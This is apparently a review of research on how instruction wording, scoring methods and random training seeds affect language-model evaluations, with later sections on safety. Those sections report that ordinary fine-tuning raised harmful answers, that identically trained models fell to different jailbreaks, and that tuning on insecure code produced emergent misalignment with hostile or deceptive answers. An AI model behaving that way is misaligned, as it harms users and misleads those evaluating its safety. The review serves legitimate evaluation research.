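In *State of What Art?* (2024), for example, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues asked Flan-T5-XL, an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion weights, to "Write a word that excludes the letter" followed by a letter. It succeeded 19% of the time, and 81% of the time when they changed "excludes" to "lacks". The accuracies they list for this task are all multiples of 1/26, so each probably comes from one item per letter of the alphabet. With so few items, chance could easily produce a difference of 10 or 15 points between two wordings, but it would not explain a difference of 62 points.

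### Early findings

Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, tested whether tuned models depend on the phrasings used in their training. They had 36 graduate students write new instructions for test tasks, then compared these with instructions from the models' training data. Average accuracy was 2.2 to 5.6 points lower with the new instructions for the five models. The spread between wordings also grew, from 2.1 to 5.2 points for the 11-billion-weight Flan-T5, but hardly at all for T0++, a version of T0, whose developers had trained it on many varied prompts.

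The losses varied by task. Alpaca-7B lost 15.7 points on sorting texts into several categories but only 2.2 on MMLU. In another test, with the largest Flan-T5, a familiar instruction for the wrong task worked better on average than a new instruction for the right one. But the familiar instructions were written for general types of task, while the students wrote most of the new ones for particular tasks, so some of the difference may come from how general the instructions were rather than from their novelty.

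Formatting alone can change a model's score. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the words of each prompt and varied only capitals, spacing, separators and the numbering of options. They sampled ten formats for each of 53 tasks and measured the gap between the best and the worst. The median gap was 7.5 points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. If scores are normally distributed across formats, the range of ten scores averages 3.1 standard deviations, so the median gap corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. Large gaps remained in bigger models, in prompts with more worked examples, and in the instruction-tuned version of Falcon-7B.

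Variation of this size can change which model looks better. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that it trailed by at least 2 points in another. Mizrahi and colleagues studied such reversals on a larger scale, with 20 models, 39 tasks and about 5,000 paraphrases. On one task, T0pp, a T0 model, ranked first with one wording and ninth with another.

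Mizrahi and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order under every wording and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple language tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on fifteen harder reasoning tasks. These figures are better evidence than the most striking reversals. A task with 240 paraphrases has 28,680 pairs of wordings, and the researchers illustrated their results with the pair that agreed least. They also scored each wording on only 100 items, so closely matched models would change places even if wording had no effect.

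### A before-and-after test at three sizes

*When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (Choi, 2026) measured the same models' sensitivity before and after training, which none of these other studies did. It used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights that had already been through general instruction tuning. Choi then used LoRA to adapt them to a single task with one fixed instruction. The experiment therefore measures what task-specific fine-tuning adds, not how a base model's sensitivity changes when it first learns to follow instructions.

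The task was to judge whether a passage answers a search query. Choi trained models on 10,000 pairs of queries and passages, with three random seeds for each condition. Each model then ranked 100 candidate passages per query by how much more probable it rated the label "Relevant" than "Irrelevant". The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and measures the quality of the top ten results. Choi repeated the test with ten paraphrases of the instruction, none identical to a training instruction.

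One of the ten instructions was "Does the passage answer the query?", followed by the two permitted labels. Another took several sentences to describe the input, the decision and the output format. Before fine-tuning, the smallest model scored 0.200 with the short instruction and 0.415 with the long one.

Choi compared two training instructions. The brief one asked whether the passage answers the query. The detailed one also defined relevance and ruled out passages that merely touch on the topic. The table shows instruction sensitivity, which Choi calculated for each seed and then averaged.

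| Model | Before fine-tuning | After, brief instruction | After, detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0086 | 0.0059 | 0.0083 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0174 | 0.0165 | 0.0155 |

Sensitivity fell by 67–71% in the smallest model and by 54–57% in the middle one. Average scores also rose, from 0.375 to over 0.50 in the smallest model, mainly because scores with the worst wordings moved closer to the rest. That model's score with the short question about the passage rose from 0.200 to 0.480 after training on the brief instruction.

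In the 8-billion-weight model, sensitivity fell after training on the brief instruction and rose after training on the detailed one, though neither change on its own is distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two changes is more reliable, at 0.0103 with a 95% interval of 0.0021 to 0.0173, and it had the same sign in all three seeds. Training on a third instruction, of intermediate detail, differed from training on the brief one by almost the same amount. Gemma-2-9B showed a smaller difference in the same direction, with an interval that includes zero, and Mistral-7B showed no difference.

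One paraphrase, the short question, accounts for most of the rise in the spread of average scores at 8 billion weights. After training on the detailed instruction, the model's average score improved on eight of the ten paraphrases, but fell from 0.702 to 0.690 on the short question and by half as much on one other. Without the short question, the spread is about 0.013 both before and after this training. It is about 0.007 after training on the brief instruction, so the two training instructions still lead to different spreads.

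The short question's score also varied across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.020 over the three runs. That is larger than the sensitivity itself, and most other paraphrases had standard deviations below 0.01. A single training run could therefore have misled readers about how the model handles that wording. Choi's intervals reflect the choice of test queries but not of seeds or paraphrases, so they understate the uncertainty about a new run or a new set of wordings.

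### Why two comparisons of base and tuned models disagree

Two other studies compared base models with their released instruction-tuned versions and reached opposite conclusions. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, found that tuned models were often more sensitive. (The same group later experimented with loss weightings for instruction tuning.) Their index measures how much the probability of a response changes when another version of the prompt replaces the one that produced it. For N versions x₁, …, x_N and the responses y₁, …, y_N that the model gives to them, the index is

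ψ = 1/(N(N − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) × |log p(yⱼ | xᵢ) − log p(yⱼ | xⱼ)|

where Lⱼ is the number of tokens in response yⱼ. The sums run over all pairs of versions, and the result is then averaged over many prompts. It doesn't matter whether any response is correct.

Chatterjee and colleagues tested four pairs of models on MMLU and on open-ended requests from the Alpaca dataset. For each prompt they made 20 versions with different formats and 20 paraphrases. They also tuned two base models on the FLAN data alone, to separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of later training stages.

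| Model | MMLU, formats | MMLU, paraphrases | Alpaca, formats | Alpaca, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base | 1.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Llama-2-7B, FLAN data only | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B, released chat version | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 1.22 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Mistral-7B, FLAN data only | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Mistral-7B, released instruct version | 1.46 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

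The effect of tuning depended on whether the prompt's wording or its format changed. On open-ended requests, all four released models were more sensitive to paraphrases than their base models, but none was more sensitive to formats. On MMLU, tuning on the FLAN data alone reduced format sensitivity by 80% for Llama-2 and 45% for Mistral, probably because FLAN contains many multiple-choice questions in a variety of templates. Tuning on FLAN barely changed Llama-2's sensitivity to paraphrases, so the large rise in the chat version must come from other training data or later training stages.

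Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, tested 50 open models and found almost all tuned versions less sensitive than their base models. They looked inside the prediction instead of at the final answer. Their measure starts from v, the log-odds that the model gives to the correct answer, and hides different combinations of words in the question to see how v changes. The interaction between two words is

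I = v(both words) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

In the phrase "green hand", meaning a beginner, the two words together have an effect that neither has alone. If v is 3.0 with both words, 0.5 with "green" only, 1.0 with "hand" only and 0.2 with neither, the interaction is 3.0 − 0.5 − 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.7. Larger groups of words have interactions too.

Qin and colleagues then changed the prompt's format and compared the strongest interactions before and after. They divided the change in each interaction by the average of its sizes before and after, which gives 0 if nothing changed and 2 if the sign flipped. The models' averages ranged from 1.27 to 1.75. An interaction that grows to about four and a half times its original size scores 1.27, so internal calculations changed a great deal even in the model with the lowest average. Most of the strongest interactions changed substantially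 even when the model's answer did not.

The studies disagree partly because they changed the instructions in different ways. Qin and colleagues' main experiments varied only details such as capitals and separators, and Chatterjee and colleagues also found that tuning usually made models less sensitive to format. But Qin and colleagues found the same advantage for tuned models when they paraphrased and reordered instructions on a set of open-ended tasks, so the type of change cannot fully explain the disagreement.

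Confidence also affects the two measures differently. Suppose a base model gives answer A a probability of 55% with one wording and 45% with another, and the rest goes to answer B. A tuned model gives A 95% with the first wording and 5% with the second. Both models switch from A to B, so their accuracy changes equally, but the POSIX index is 0.20 for the base model and 2.94 for the tuned one. Tuning can concentrate a model's probability on fewer outputs, as it did for InstructGPT, and the index will then rise even if answers change no more often. Qin and colleagues rescaled each model's interactions to a common range, which largely removes differences in overall confidence.

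A standard deviation of scores has a different weakness. It is almost zero for a base model that fails with every wording, and it may rise simply because the model learns to do the task with some wordings. The smallest models in Choi's experiment could already do the task fairly well with some wordings, so their scores with the other wordings had room to catch up. Whether tuning "reduces sensitivity" therefore depends partly on how well the model did before tuning and on whether sensitivity is measured in correct answers, probabilities or internal calculations.

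### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers mark answers. Many evaluations compare the probabilities of the answer options or search the output for an exact string. If a new wording leads the model to give the right answer in another form, these methods may count it as wrong.

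Mizrahi and colleagues asked an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, which of two words rhymes with a third. Changing a comma to a colon raised its accuracy from 8% to 85%. Guessing between two words would give about 50%, so a score of 8% suggests the model often answered in a form the scoring program didn't accept.

To test their argument, Hua and colleagues gave seven models twelve versions of each prompt and scored the answers in two ways. The first method compared the probabilities of the answer options, and the second used another language model to compare the written answers with the correct ones. On a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2-9B's score across versions was 28 points with the first method and 0.5 points with the second. Rankings of the four open models were also more consistent with the second method, with an average correlation between versions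 of 0.92 instead of 0.30.

The problem is poor scoring rules, not automatic scoring in general. On a mathematics benchmark, Hua and colleagues scored answers with a program that recognises equivalent expressions, and the results were about as stable as the AI judge's. They also had people mark 600 answers from each of six benchmarks, and the people largely agreed with the judge.

The same human ratings show that wording still affected individual answers. Across the six benchmarks, the verdict varied among the twelve versions for 27% of questions. On GPQA, it varied for 48%. Gains on some questions can cancel losses on others and leave the average score almost unchanged, as happened when Bui and colleagues repeated fine-tuning with different seeds.

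Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, measured this more directly in four models and found that, on average, 54% of the variability in results for individual examples came from the pairing of a particular wording with a particular example. A wording that helped with one question often hurt with another, so even the best wording for a whole task will be a poor choice for some inputs.

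Whether a formatting failure matters depends on the use. A person reading "The answer is Paris" doesn't mind that the instructions asked for one word, but a program that expects only "Paris" may stop working. For that use, an AI judge that ignores the format would hide a real problem.

Choi tested the scoring objection on a second task, judging whether a product matches a search. In free generation, Qwen3-8B wrote its answer and a program matched the start of the text to a label. In forced choice, the program picked the more probable of the two labels. Choi used two training instructions, the first and last of the ten test wordings.

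| Scoring method | Before fine-tuning | After training on the first wording | After training on the last wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation | 0.0121 | 0.0141 | 0.0171 |
| Forced choice | 0.0136 | 0.0119 | 0.0138 |

Fine-tuning seemed to increase sensitivity with free generation, but with forced choice it lowered sensitivity slightly or left it the same. Average accuracy was almost the same with either method. The model wrote a valid label more than 99.8% of the time, so failures to follow the format cannot explain the difference in sensitivity.

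But the differences are small, and Choi gives no confidence intervals for them. The accuracies before fine-tuning are all multiples of 1/600, which suggests that the test had 600 items. If so, the largest gap between the two methods, 0.0033, is about two answers. A standard deviation estimated from ten wordings is also uncertain by roughly a quarter of its value.

Part of the apparent increase comes from including the training instruction in the test. After training on the first wording, the model scored 70.3% with that wording and between 65.7% and 68.3% with the others. Excluding the first wording, the spread of the average scores fell from about 0.0125 before training to 0.0084 afterwards. Fine-tuning on one instruction can therefore favour that instruction while making the model more consistent across the rest. This did not happen with the last wording, where the spread across the other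 wordings rose from about 0.0124 to 0.0149 after training.

Choi's experiment shows that scoring can change the apparent effect of fine-tuning, but it doesn't test Hua and colleagues' proposed solution, because Choi did not use an AI judge. Choi used the two kinds of scoring that Hua and colleagues criticise: forced choice, which compares the probabilities of labels, and free generation, which matches exact text.

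### Training on varied wordings

If a model depends too much on one wording, an obvious remedy is to train it on several. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, compared the main ways of doing this on two Llama and two Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. They trained the models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 from other types of task, the same split that the T0 developers used. They scored answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with a reference answer.

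The simplest methods change only which wordings appear together during training. Training programs process examples in batches and update the model's weights after each batch. A developer can shuffle all the wordings together, put every wording of an example in the same batch, or use a single wording per batch. The single-wording schedule follows PAFT (prompt-agnostic fine-tuning), a 2025 method that generates paraphrases with a language model and switches between them during training.

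Two other methods add a term to the loss. Contrastive instruction tuning, or CoIN, pulls together the model's internal representations of equivalent instructions and pushes apart those of instructions that look alike but mean different things. PPCL penalises differences between the model's predictions for two wordings of the same example, so the extra term is zero when the predictions match.

Training with one wording per batch helped the small models most. Compared with training on one wording per dataset, it raised the score with the worst wording from 0.210 to 0.363 for Llama3.2-1B and from 0.308 to 0.449 for Qwen3-0.6B. Extra training on a single wording did not produce the same gains. For Llama3.1-8B, several of the multi-wording methods lowered the score with the worst wording.

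Neither CoIN nor PPCL reliably improved on the best of these simpler schedules by this measure, though CoIN had the best average score on Qwen3-8B. Sadrieh and Štefánik traced CoIN's weakness to where it applied the extra loss. The loss strongly separated representations at the answer labels, where it was computed, but had little effect at the end of the prompt, before the model had seen an answer. PPCL made the Llama models' predictions more alike on the training tasks, but this advantage disappeared on new tasks.

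After training with each method, the gap between the best and worst wordings was still 40% to 57% of performance. Varied wording therefore improves robustness but is far from removing the problem. Sadrieh and Štefánik tuned the learning rate for each method but used CoIN's published settings for its extra loss, so better settings might narrow its deficit. Their significance tests compare finished runs, and small differences between methods could change with another seed.

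They also investigated why mixing all wordings in one batch worked less well. Each wording produces its own gradient, and these gradients mostly pointed the same way but partly cancelled each other, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54. At least two wordings pushed in opposite directions on 57% to 64% of the weights, which is less than if the directions were random, when even three wordings would disagree on 75%.

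In a more detailed thesis on this work, Sadrieh tried to reduce the cancellation. One method, Prompt-TIES, ignores very small gradient values, finds the majority direction for each weight and averages only the values that agree with it. If three wordings give a weight gradients of 4, 2 and −3, the ordinary average is 1, while Prompt-TIES averages only 4 and 2 to get 3. Prompt-DARE works similarly but drops values at random before combining the rest. These methods nearly halved the variance for individual examples in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy. In their experiments, Sadrieh and Štefánik fully fine-tuned only the two small models and used LoRA for the 8-billion-weight models.

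Developers can also make a model more robust after instruction tuning. Sun and colleagues left the tuned model's weights fixed and trained a short sequence of artificial tokens to put before each prompt. They trained these tokens to make correct answers more likely and to make predictions for equivalent instructions more similar. For Alpaca-7B, accuracy with unfamiliar instructions rose from 42.9% to 46.6% on a set of varied tasks. Training all the weights further on the paraphrases instead lowered accuracy to 42.1%. More varied data can therefore do harm if the extra training makes the model worse at what it already does well.

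### Larger and newer models

In the newest tests, larger models are generally less sensitive to rewording. Even before Choi's fine-tuning, Qwen3's sensitivity was 0.0905 with 1.7 billion weights and 0.0126 with 8 billion. In Qin and colleagues' comparison of 50 models, sensitivity fell with size within each model series, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was the least sensitive overall. Mixture-of-experts models were more sensitive than ordinary ones, even when both used a similar number of weights per token. Qin and colleagues suggest that a small change in the prompt may send the text through different parts of the network. Many large open models now use the mixture-of-experts design, which could offset some of the benefit of their size.

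Older studies did not find larger models less sensitive to wording. The drop in performance from unfamiliar instructions did not shrink as Flan-T5 grew from 80 million to 11 billion weights. Chatterjee and colleagues found that OLMo was more sensitive to wording on MMLU with 7 billion weights than with 1 billion. Sadrieh cites work by Cao and colleagues in which the standard deviation across prompts rose slightly, from 13.3 to 15.6 points, between the 7- and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama-2-chat. These studies differ in their models, wordings and measures, so they cannot show whether newer training methods have made size more helpful.

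The evidence for commercial models is older and narrower. When an AI judge graded the answers, Hua and colleagues found standard deviations between 0.4 and 2 points for GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on the school science questions. These models answered about 94% to 96% of the questions correctly, which left little room for wording to matter. The 2026 experiments by Choi, Qin and Sadrieh all used open models and did not test that year's leading commercial models. Harder tasks with many acceptable answers would be a better test of those models, especially if researchers recorded how often individual answers change as well as the average score.

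## Repeated runs compared on bias and safety

Retraining a model with a new random seed can change its accuracy by several points. It may also change the model's behaviour, such as which requests it refuses or how easily an irrelevant detail affects its judgements. Developers often test such behaviour on a single trained copy, so their results may not hold for another copy.

### Harmful answers after ordinary fine-tuning

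In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on the general instruction datasets Dolly and Alpaca. They used 14,624 examples from each, none about safety. They trained with LoRA for five passes over the data and repeated every run with five seeds. After each pass, they gave the model 440 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, which covers 44 categories such as hate speech and financial crime. Another model judged the answers, and the harmfulness score is the share of requests that the tested model substantially helped with.

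Harmfulness rose substantially in all four pairings of model and dataset, but the size of the rise depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, copies of Llama-3.2-1B trained for four passes over Dolly scored from 0.73 to 0.82, a gap of about 40 requests. One run would have been enough to show that harmfulness rises, but not to test a remedy that lowers the score by 0.05.

To check whether fine-tuning itself made Llama more harmful, Fraser and colleagues had it answer the questions in the datasets and then trained it on its own answers. Harmfulness stayed much lower, so most of the rise came from the datasets' answers.

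It is less clear what the models had lost. Fraser and colleagues describe both as instruction-tuned, but the names they give, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, are the developers' names for the base models. If the study did start from base models, some of the rise may reflect the models learning to answer requests of any kind, including harmful ones.

By contrast, five copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini tuned on Alpaca through the company's fine-tuning service were safer on average than the original, though their scores also varied widely. The service's log recorded a safety check after training, and Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added further safeguards. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effects of fine-tuning itself.

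### Training noise and sampling noise

The range from 0.73 to 0.82 reflects chance in both training and sampling, because the models drew their answers at random at a temperature of 0.7. To separate the two, Fraser and colleagues tested one copy five times at that temperature, which shows the effect of sampling, and five copies at a temperature of zero, which shows the effect of training. Results varied somewhat in both kinds of test. When asked for an insult aimed at Asian students, one copy of Llama rebuked the user in one sample and wrote xenophobic remarks in another.

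Random sampling could explain roughly half of the observed 9-point range. With 440 requests and a score near 0.78, it gives a standard deviation of at most √(0.78 × 0.22 / 440) = 0.020, or 2 points. Five scores with that standard deviation typically span 4.6 points. Training probably accounts for much of the rest. But the 9-point range was the widest of 40, so it overstates the usual spread.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four finished models on 876 harmful prompts to measure sampling noise alone, so the seed controlled only how the software drew answers. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. The table shows the percentage of prompts whose label changed at least once over five draws.

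| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 |

Labels changed even at a temperature of zero, which Larsen attributes to small numerical differences in the hardware and to inconsistency in the judge. Labels were by far the least stable for requests for copyrighted text, while the 15 prompts about self-harm almost always got the same label.

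These changes matter more for individual prompts than for a model's total score. Llama 3.1 8B refused about 79% of the time. By the same calculation, sampling would give its refusal rate over 876 prompts a standard deviation of at most 1.4 points. An evaluator can reduce sampling noise further by asking each question several times, but reducing training noise requires more training runs.

### Thirty-two cognitive biases

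*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) studies cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. One is anchoring, where an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself. In the anchoring test, the model plays a manager who must decide what share of testing equipment to allocate to a new procedure. A neutral prompt asks only for the share, while a second prompt asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74% before asking for the share.

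For 30 of the 32 biases, the score for each pair of prompts is, in simplified form,

bias = k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

where a₁ is the answer to the neutral prompt and a₂ the answer to the altered one. The constant k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the model shifted in the direction the bias predicts. If a model answers 50% to the neutral anchoring prompt and 60% to the altered one, k is −1 and the score is −1 × (50 − 60) / 60 = 0.17. Each of these biases has 1,000 test cases. For the other two biases, the score is the difference in how often the model picks a particular option.

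Itzhak and colleagues tuned OLMo-7B on Tulu-2 (a collection of conversations) and T5-11B on the FLAN data, with three seeds each. The table shows some of the OLMo scores next to those of the version its developers released.

| Test | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Released version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Halo effect | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Negativity bias | −0.03 | −0.68 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
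| Status-quo bias | −0.53 | −0.44 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| Stereotyping | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Two copies leaned against the status quo and the third leaned towards it, although all three had similar MMLU accuracy. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that bias scores varied only slightly more across seeds than MMLU scores, but their comparison used MMLU's 17 subcategories, which can vary more than the total. Across all 32 biases, the standard deviation for these OLMo runs averages 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1. Overall MMLU accuracy moved by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the change in bias.

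Averaging over three seeds gave steadier results, which correlated with the released models' scores at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Itzhak and colleagues count the original bias as preserved in about two thirds of cases, but this includes many biases that the released model barely showed. They treat scores within 0.088 of zero as neutral. The released OLMo had 11 scores outside that range, and most of the new runs matched its direction on only four of them. For T5, they matched on 8 of 17. The mismatch may be partly because the new runs used LoRA and, for T5, only 350,000 of FLAN's 15 million examples, and because each released model is itself a single run.

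### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak and colleagues also tuned each base model on the other's dataset, again with three seeds, to compare the effects of pretraining and instruction data. If instruction data determine a model's biases, the models tuned on FLAN should resemble each other whatever their base model, but if pretraining does, all the OLMo models should resemble each other.

They treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and tested how well the points formed groups. One of their measures, the silhouette score, is the average over all models of

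(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is a model's average distance to the others in its own group and b is its average distance to the models in the other group. A score near 1 means the groups are far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. Grouping by base model gave 0.104, grouping by instruction data gave 0.028 and random grouping gave 0.014. The same ranking appeared in six fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral from other developers, where base model gave 0.096 and instruction data 0.014.

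Pretraining therefore mattered more than instruction data, which fits the view that tuning mostly brings out what a base model already contains. But 0.104 is a low score. Models with the same base were on average 1.18 apart, and models with different bases 1.33. If these are ordinary straight-line distances, the published scores imply that two runs differing only in their seed were about 1.1 apart, so a new seed alone would produce most of the distance between any two of these models.

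The main experiment also used only two base models, which differ in size and architecture as well as training text. It cannot show which of these differences shaped the biases, or whether a second pretraining run on the same text would have produced the same ones.

### Refusals after repeated pretraining

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of a second pretraining run, though on refusals instead of cognitive biases. They started with 75 base models of a billion weights each, pretrained on 25 datasets with three seeds per dataset. They put each one through Tülu 3's SFT stage and then DPO, using two seeds that changed only the order of the examples, which gave 150 models. They collected 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreaks, prompts that wrap a harmful request in text meant to get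 past a model's refusals.

For every prompt, Chang and colleagues recorded how often each model failed to refuse, then compared models by the correlation between these rates. The correlation averaged 0.984 when only the post-training seed differed and 0.811 when the pretraining seed differed. Changing the pretraining data as well lowered it only to 0.779. Which prompts get past a model therefore depends heavily on the particular pretraining run and very little on the order of the fine-tuning examples. Models differed even when the pretraining seed was fixed. After one pretraining run was repeated twice with its original seed, models from the three runs correlated at only 0.844.

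A correlation does not measure differences in overall level. If one copy failed to refuse ten points more often on every prompt, its correlation with the other would still be 1. Chang and colleagues therefore analysed the average failure rate separately. They attribute 49% of its variance to the pretraining data, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed. The margins of error are wide, and the data may account for as little as 12% or as much as 70%.

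A single model's failure rate typically differed from the average for its pretraining data by 3.44 points. Splitting that variance 32 to 19 between the pretraining run and the post-training seed implies standard deviations of roughly 2.7 and 2.1 points. With only one model per dataset, Chang and colleagues would have ranked two datasets in the wrong order 23.4% of the time.

The automatic judge often missed refusals. It put the average failure rate at 53%, while a check against human labels suggests 28%. The pattern also appeared in human labels for four of the models, so the judge's errors probably did not create it. It may not be as strong in models much larger than a billion weights.

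Even a short stretch of pretraining can affect later behaviour. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared several branches of one pretraining run that differed only in about the last 1% of the text. All the branches then received the same SFT and DPO. According to Chang and colleagues, they refused similarly after SFT but differently after the full post-training.

### Emergent misalignment

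In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o began to give hostile or deceptive answers to unrelated questions after they fine-tuned it to write insecure code. They called this emergent misalignment. Because this fine-tuning covered one narrow task, changing the random seed may not have the same effects as it does in general instruction tuning.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on 12 open models, using two seeds for all but one. For each seed, they tuned one copy on insecure code and another on secure code. Each copy then completed 240 open-ended sentences three times, and a judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully aligned. The table shows how much lower the insecure copy scored for six of the models, with p-values in brackets.

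| Model | One seed | Other seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 (<0.001) | 4.42 (<0.001) |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 (<0.001) | 1.21 (<0.001) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (0.051) | 2.06 (<0.001) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (0.205) | 2.29 (0.010) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (0.192) | 1.00 (<0.001) |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.33 (0.057) | −0.37 (0.038) |

Schreiber and Goldstein call the effect consistent in DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, and inconsistent in the next three models because it was significant with only one of the two seeds. Calling it inconsistent makes the seeds look further apart than they were. For Llama-3.1-70B, the p-values imply standard errors of about 0.5 for one seed and at most 0.6 for the other. The two estimates differ by 1.07, and that difference has a standard error of up to 0.8, so the true effect could easily be the same with both seeds. The same applies to the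 other two models.

The results disagree most clearly for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Schreiber and Goldstein class as unaffected. Its two results have opposite signs, and the gap of 0.70 is almost three times its standard error of 0.25. These standard errors may be too small, since the three completions of each sentence are probably similar, but this is still the best evidence in the table that a new seed changed the outcome.

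Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned, and they recommend stopping training in between. But the stopping point also depended on the seed. For Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment came at step 24 of 40 with one seed and at step 12 with the other. A developer who reused the stopping point from one run on another could stop too late.

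Other researchers have pooled several runs. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found that 27.7% of answers were misaligned across three seeds of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model (95% interval 21.3% to 34.6%). Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, used three seeds for most mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. On some questions, adding more insecure code seemed to make GPT-4o less misaligned. To check this, they trained six copies at three of the mixtures, and the pattern held.

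Single runs are still common. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers 104 combinations of model and dataset with one seed each, because more seeds would have taken too much computing time. The researchers acknowledge that their error estimates leave out most of the variation between training runs.

### What a test of one copy can establish

The fine-tuning seed barely affected which jailbreaks worked or, in the Greek models that Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained, the language and length of the reasoning. It had a large effect on individual cognitive biases and the overall rate of harmful answers.

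One possible explanation is that a behaviour is stable when the base model or the training data strongly favour it, and unstable when the model is about equally likely to behave either way. In a small example that fits this explanation, three seeds of one recipe for *ufakzeka-1* (2026), a Turkish chat model with 151 million weights, gave 46, 30 and 59 failures on a test of the model's identity. On a test of refusals, the score rose from 34 to 64 out of 64 after the developers added a kind of example that had been missing from the data, and it then stayed the same across seeds.

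A safety test of a released model can describe that copy well if evaluators use enough prompts, draw several answers to each and choose settings like those of real users, but it is much weaker evidence about the recipe used to tune the model. Suppose a developer tunes one base model with two recipes, once each, and the post-training seed adds a standard deviation of 2.1 points, as in Chang and colleagues' models. The difference between the two results has a standard deviation of 2.1 × √2 = 3.0 points, so a gap of less than about 6 points could easily be due to chance. More fine-tuning runs would reduce this noise but would not show whether the better recipe is also better for another base model.

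A safety result also stops applying once someone trains the released model further. Fraser and colleagues' runs with Dolly and Alpaca show that even harmless data can change the result, and that two people who train on the same data may get models that differ in safety.

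## Explanations of why runs diverge, and averaging as a test of them

Two runs of the same recipe start out almost identical. A new seed changes the order of the examples and, with LoRA, the starting values of some small matrices. A full explanation of why the finished models differ has to cover where these first differences come from and why further training doesn't remove them. Researchers have tested parts of this explanation on instruction tuning, but much of it comes from experiments with BERT and other small classifiers.

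### Where the first differences come from

When two runs use different data orders, their first batches give different gradients, so their weights differ after one step. Each later gradient depends on the current weights, so the runs never receive quite the same updates, even after they have seen the same examples.

LoRA adds a second source. Call its two small matrices B (4,096 by 8, for example) and A (8 by 4,096), so that their product BA is the change to the weight matrix. A usually starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so the product is zero and training starts from the original model. Let G be the gradient that full fine-tuning would use for this matrix. The gradient for B is then GAᵀ, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped, and the gradient for A is BᵀG, which is zero at first. One simple training step with learning rate η therefore changes the weight matrix by

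−η × G × AᵀA

Full fine-tuning would change the weight matrix by −ηG. In LoRA, the extra factor AᵀA keeps only the part of the gradient G that lies along A's eight rows, out of 4,096 directions. A new seed gives A eight new directions, so two LoRA runs differ from the first step even with the same examples. Training then adjusts A as well, which loosens this restriction.

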